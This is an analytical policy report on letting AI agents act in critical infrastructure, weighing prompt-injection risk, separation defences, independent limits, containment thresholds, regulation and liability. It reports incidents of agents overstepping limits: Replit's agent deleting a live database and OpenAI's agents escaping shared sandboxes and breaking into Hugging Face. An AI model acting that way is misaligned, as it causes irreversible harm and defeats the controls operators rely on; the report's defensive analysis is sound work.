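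The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the May 2026 guidance on AI agents jointly with CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. But they also report that agents already work in critical infrastructure, and they recommend that several agents and a person approve any high-stakes action. An operator that kept to low-risk tasks would have no high-stakes actions to approve, so the agencies presumably expect some operators to go further than they advise.

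Neither document is binding. The December principles describe every action in them as voluntary, and the May guidance carries a notice that it is general material, not legal advice. A hospital that followed the May guidance could let an agent order filters from a catalogue, but it could not use the agent in this report's example, which reads staff e-mail and can adjust the ventilation in an isolation room.

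### The argument for exclusion

The case for keeping agents out has three premises:

1. Anyone who can write something an agent reads may be able to steer the agent.
2. No available defence makes the chance of this negligible against an attacker who keeps trying.
3. Some systems can do such serious harm that only a negligible chance is acceptable.

If all three are true, an agent that reads untrusted content should have no authority over those systems.

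How small a chance counts as negligible depends on the system. The standard IEC 61511 sets explicit targets for safety functions in industrial plants. A function of the lowest grade may fail in up to one dangerous event in ten, the next grade in up to one in a hundred, and the grade above that in up to one in a thousand. In the 2025 Gray Swan competition on planted text, 0.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against the best model, which would fit the middle of these three grades if attacks were random. But attackers look for wording that works and then reuse it, whereas a valve doesn't fail more often because someone has studied it. A low average rate of successful attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a low failure rate for a valve.

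#### Trusted inputs only

An operator can prevent outsiders from steering an agent by giving it no input that an outsider could have written, as Google did with its data-centre cooling system. The hospital could build an agent that reads only airflow data and requests from the hospital's own engineers.

This answers the argument for such an agent, but it removes the hospital's reason for wanting a language model, which was that work orders and complaints arrive as ordinary prose. Without them, a conventional control program or a small predictive model could do most of the remaining work. Someone may also steal an engineer's account and use it to send text that the hospital treats as trusted.

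#### Enforced separation

Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES challenge the claim that no defence is good enough. Persistence gains an attacker little against them.

These defences don't stop false data, and they suit only tasks whose steps the operator can set in advance. The premise about defences is too broad. It still holds when an agent is asked to deal with whatever has arrived in the mailbox, but not when it orders filters from a fixed supplier.

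#### Independent limits

The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on what the surrounding equipment allows. If a separate controller restores the pressure in a hospital isolation room whenever it drifts, a malicious setpoint may waste some energy and a few hours of an engineer's time, and the hospital can accept a small chance of that.

Limits protect only against harms that somebody foresaw and could measure. They are also weaker for data than for machinery. A safety controller can return pressure to a safe level within a minute, but no equipment can take back a patient's records once they are on a stranger's server, so a limit on data has to act before the data leaves.

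The argument for exclusion holds only where an agent must read outside text, its actions could do severe and lasting harm, and neither separation nor an independent limit protects against that harm. Its supporters often claim it covers more cases than this. In the hospital, it rules out control of the isolation rooms and free access to patient records, but not small airflow changes in treatment rooms.

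### People and old software also fail

Anyone who rejects agents because they can fail has to explain why the same standard does not apply to the people and programs already in charge. Hospitals that exclude agents still have ventilation failures. Engineers mistype setpoints, and employees believe fraudulent e-mails. Staff at the Saudi plant hit by the Triton attack had left the safety controllers' keys in the programming position, and the CrowdStrike outage happened without an attacker or an AI agent.

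The right comparison is between the hospital with the agent and the hospital without it. Suppose staff errors endanger two rooms a year. If the agent endangers one more room but prevents two such incidents by spotting clogged filters early, patients are better off with it, but if it prevents none, they are worse off. Very little public evidence shows how many incidents agents cause or prevent in real buildings.

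The agent has three disadvantages. It usually works alongside the engineer instead of replacing her, so the hospital risks the agent's mistakes as well as hers. Its faults can be harder to find and fix than a conventional program's, because a conventional program tends to repeat the same fault under the same conditions, while an agent may behave differently on the next attempt. A vendor's faulty update can also affect hundreds of hospitals, while one engineer's mistake affects only one.

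People also get tired, forget things, and can't be made to check every room every ten minutes. That is a good reason to let software monitor the rooms, but a weaker reason to let it change conditions in them.

### The argument for access

Supporters of wider access point to the speed of attacks, the shortage of staff and the savings from automation.

CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. It gives no count, but the victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes John Harmon of the security company Elastic, whose research found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes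 after the initial infection. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes in the trade magazine POWER that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an incident.

Both men work for companies that sell to defenders. Elastic's average also measures the time until attackers first use a stolen login, which may be well before they do any damage. But even if the true figures were several times longer, a hospital whose only security specialist is asleep at home would respond too slowly.

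Harmon also cites an Elastic finding that two-thirds of security teams lose a full day each week combining data from separate tools. Small utilities may have no security team.

The savings are real in some places, such as Google's data centres, where the company reported using 30 per cent less energy for cooling. Officials want more such uses, and according to ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G*, CISA's strategy to 2030 commits the agency to lead the assessment and deployment of AI that can improve the running of critical infrastructure. However, some of the figures in circulation are not evidence. The 25 per cent cut in downtime and 15 per cent cut in maintenance costs in the December 2025 principles are an imaginary company's targets for an AI maintenance project.

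Software that saves energy has to be able to change setpoints, but it doesn't need to read e-mail, and Google's system didn't. The staff shortage is a reason to have agents collect logs, sort alerts and draft reports, which they can do with read-only access. The speed of attacks is the only strong reason to let an agent act alone.

### How much authority speed requires

Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive within seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. Most of that hour is spent finding a manager and waiting for her to weigh a possible threat against the disruption a shutdown would cause.

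An operator can make much of that decision in advance. In its alert, CISA asks organisations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. The alert is about human responders, but the same idea works for software. Few response tasks have to happen within minutes, and the urgent ones require little authority.

| Task | Needed within minutes? | Authority required |
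|---|---|---|
| Notice the intrusion | Yes | Read the logs |
| Cut an infected office computer off the network | Yes | Isolate one device for a limited time |
| Stop a thief from using a stolen login | Yes | Suspend one account |
| Work out how the intruder got in | No | Read logs and copies of disks |
| Rebuild machines and restore data | No | Broad, under supervision |
| Move a ventilation unit to manual control | Sometimes | An engineer on site |

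Whether software should isolate a device without asking depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the device is infected, *H* the harm avoided by isolating an infected device at once, and *C* the cost of isolating a healthy one. Isolation is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose that disconnecting a healthy office laptop wastes €50 of someone's time, and that leaving an infected one connected for an hour does €50,000 of damage. Software should then disconnect the laptop even if the chance of infection is only 0.1 per cent. Disconnecting the controller of an occupied isolation room may stop the extract fan, and reconnecting it may not undo the harm. If that harm could be as great as the harm from the intruder, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and an engineer should check first.

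An agent that defends a network is also vulnerable because it has to read suspicious e-mails, logs and files, many of them written by attackers. Planted text could cause it to ignore the infected machine or isolate 200 healthy ones. The hospital can guard against mass isolation with ordinary software that lets the agent disconnect only, say, five office computers an hour, reconnects each one after 30 minutes unless a person extends the isolation, and blocks any command to disconnect a building controller. But a device may still be infected when the software reconnects it.

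A defender who depends on a rented model may also lose it during an attack. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes "denial-of-tokens" attacks, in which someone uses up an organisation's allowance of AI processing, leaving none for legitimate users. Agencies from the five countries behind the May guidance advise reserving capacity for cyber defence and tell infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks.

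Roth's own answer relies less on speed. He recommends "defensive minimalism", which means removing every connection, feature and long-lived password that people don't need, so that an intruder can reach less. By this standard, a hospital should ask whether it needs the link between its mailbox and its ventilation before it buys another agent to guard that link.

Australia's official advice also favours giving agents narrow powers. On 24 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". But it told organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, give agents the minimum permissions, and keep human approval for high-impact actions. It also said people should be able to review what an agent did and reverse it where necessary.

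The July notice says an organisation may start an agent on low-risk work and extend the agent's autonomy as the organisation's confidence grows. The May guidance also describes gradual deployment, but it recommends only low-risk tasks for now. Neither text specifies what evidence would justify giving an agent more autonomy, so operators have to set their own test.

### The case for ordinary security practice

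A middle position between exclusion and broad access is that agents are software, which operators already know how to secure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners lean towards this view. They call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to manage them within existing security frameworks. Simonovich similarly recommends firewalls, separate network segments, least privilege and regular backups.

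Recent incidents partly support this view. Replit separated live databases from development only after its agent had deleted a live one, although programmers have long kept the two apart. OpenAI's sandboxes shared a server through which agents could communicate and escape. In both cases, familiar precautions would have prevented or reduced the damage.

CISA's November alert doesn't show that ordinary security practice can secure an operator's own agent. The alert says that attackers' agents exploit the same weaknesses with the same techniques as before, only faster and against more targets, which is a good reason to install updates and remove default passwords. But an operator's own agent poses a different risk, because it may follow a stranger's instructions while using a valid login.

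Mackoul (2026) takes the opposite view in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, a US research body. She calls the security of agents "fundamentally different" in many ways from earlier problems. Riggs and colleagues found widespread agreement among the organisations that answered NIST's request for information that the basic principles still apply but need adaptation.

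Some practices need more adaptation than others:

- **Restricting access.** Least privilege and network segments work outside the model, so they hold even after an attacker has hijacked it. The difficulty is predicting which permissions an agent's task will need.
- **Checking input.** Agents have no equivalent of the complete fix for SQL injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect strong input controls only to "partially mitigate" many common risks.
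- **Testing.** The same agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".
- **Responding to incidents.** MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes a NIST report warning that response plans built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants in the workshop behind the report warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react.

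The phrase "properly applied" also depends on a large assumption. Many industrial protocols have no built-in way to check who sent a command, and many exposed controllers still have default passwords. Simonovich notes in POWER that a system can be secure on Monday and vulnerable by Wednesday because someone discovered a new flaw on Tuesday. An operator that hasn't managed ordinary security for its pumps is unlikely to secure an agent connected to them.

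Ordinary security practice is the right place to start, and it would prevent many of the incidents seen so far. But an agent that reads outside text and can do serious harm also needs separation and independent limits, which conventional office software can often do without.

### Rules that bind operators

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law on whether an agent may control critical equipment, but several binding rules cover parts of the question.

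| Rule | Whom it binds | Would it cover the hospital's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties for critical infrastructure | Suppliers and users of AI safety components in listed sectors, from December 2027 | Probably not |
| NIS2, the EU's directive on network security | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health | Yes, if the hospital is in the EU and large enough |
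| Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | No |

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's explanatory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

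Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records, allow effective human oversight and protect the systems against manipulation by outsiders. Organisations that use the systems will have to keep the logs and assign competent people to oversee them. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives suppliers some reason to sell early.

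It is unclear which agents the category covers. An AI system that shuts a pump down when the pressure gets too high is clearly a safety component. An agent that runs the pump from day to day may not be, because the explanatory text describes safety components as parts that protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. Yet the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, and the agent that runs the pump could do at least as much harm as the system that shuts it down.

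The hospital's ventilation falls outside the listed sectors because the hospital doesn't supply heat or power to the public. The Act's rules on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, could apply to other hospital systems from August 2028.

#### NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive has no rules specific to AI agents, but it may affect them sooner than the AI Act does. It requires organisations in essential sectors, including healthcare providers, to take proportionate measures against risks to their networks. These measures include access control, business continuity plans and checks on suppliers. An organisation must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Its managers must approve the security measures and can be liable if the organisation fails to take them.

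A European hospital would therefore have to include its agent in its risk assessment, though no article of NIS2 specifies whether the agent should be allowed to change the airflow. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state has to write it into national law, and the details vary between countries. Several states did so late.

#### North American grid standards

NERC's security standards are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. They sort computer systems by how much their loss or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid. One central test is whether the effect would come within 15 minutes. Operators of the more important systems must control access, monitor their networks and test changes before making them.

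The standards were written with human users in mind. A person given access to an important grid control system must have training and a background check. An agent has no criminal record to check, and a training certificate would mean nothing once its vendor switched to a new model. An operator can apply the rules to the people who manage the agent, but that doesn't test whether the agent itself is reliable.

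The standards also largely cover only the high-voltage grid. If one vendor's agents controlled the cooling in thousands of North American offices, they might be able to change electricity demand by as much as a large power station produces. Neither the vendor nor the building owners would normally have duties under the standards.

#### After NIST's request for information

In January 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards, according to the summary by Riggs and colleagues. NIST has since worked on all three but has not created any binding rules.

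One result is its ten principles for agent identity, which rest on the view that "guardrails alone are insufficient", according to Biometric Update.

NIST, the NSA and CISA also issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include shutting down the behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. The practices are for companies that train and evaluate advanced models, so they would apply to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack but not to a hospital whose agent misread a work order. For operators, NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incident response, which may cover AI that causes harm through misuse or malfunction, even when nobody has broken into it.

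### Who is liable

Suppose an attacker uses a contractor's stolen e-mail account to send a work order, and the hospital agent follows it and weakens the pressure in an isolation room. A visitor in the corridor then catches the patient's infection. The attacker is probably impossible to find, but the visitor could seek damages from the hospital, the agent's vendor, the company that trained the model or the contractor.

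The hospital is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the agent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is hard to see why a court would be more lenient with a hospital over its ventilation agent.

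It is harder to say when a hospital has been careless. Courts usually ask what a reasonable operator would have done, but there is little established practice to compare with. A claimant could cite the May 2026 guidance as evidence that a careful hospital would have kept its agent to low-risk tasks. The guidance is voluntary, and no court has to accept it as the standard, but it may gain some legal force this way.

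The EU is changing vendors' liability through a new Product Liability Directive, which expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer remains just as liable if a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the harm.

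Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. This leaves open whether vulnerability to prompt injection is a defect. A vendor could argue that nobody knows how to make a language model immune, and that the hospital chose to connect it to an isolation room. The visitor could reply that a vendor who knew this should not have sold an agent with that connection. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made some claims based on carelessness easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

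In the United States, state law mainly governs these questions, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The hospital and its vendor can agree by contract how to share the cost, but the contract generally can't take away the visitor's claim. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to define legal accountability for agents in their policies. Such a policy helps settle who inside the hospital is accountable for the agent, but it doesn't bind a court or an injured visitor.

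Proving fault may be as difficult as settling the legal question. The same agencies describe a case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents each contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs make it hard to tell which component caused the error. In the hospital, the vendor may hold the agent's instructions, the model company the model's outputs, and the hospital the pressure readings. Unless the contracts require all three to keep and share these records, the visitor may be unable to show who was at fault.
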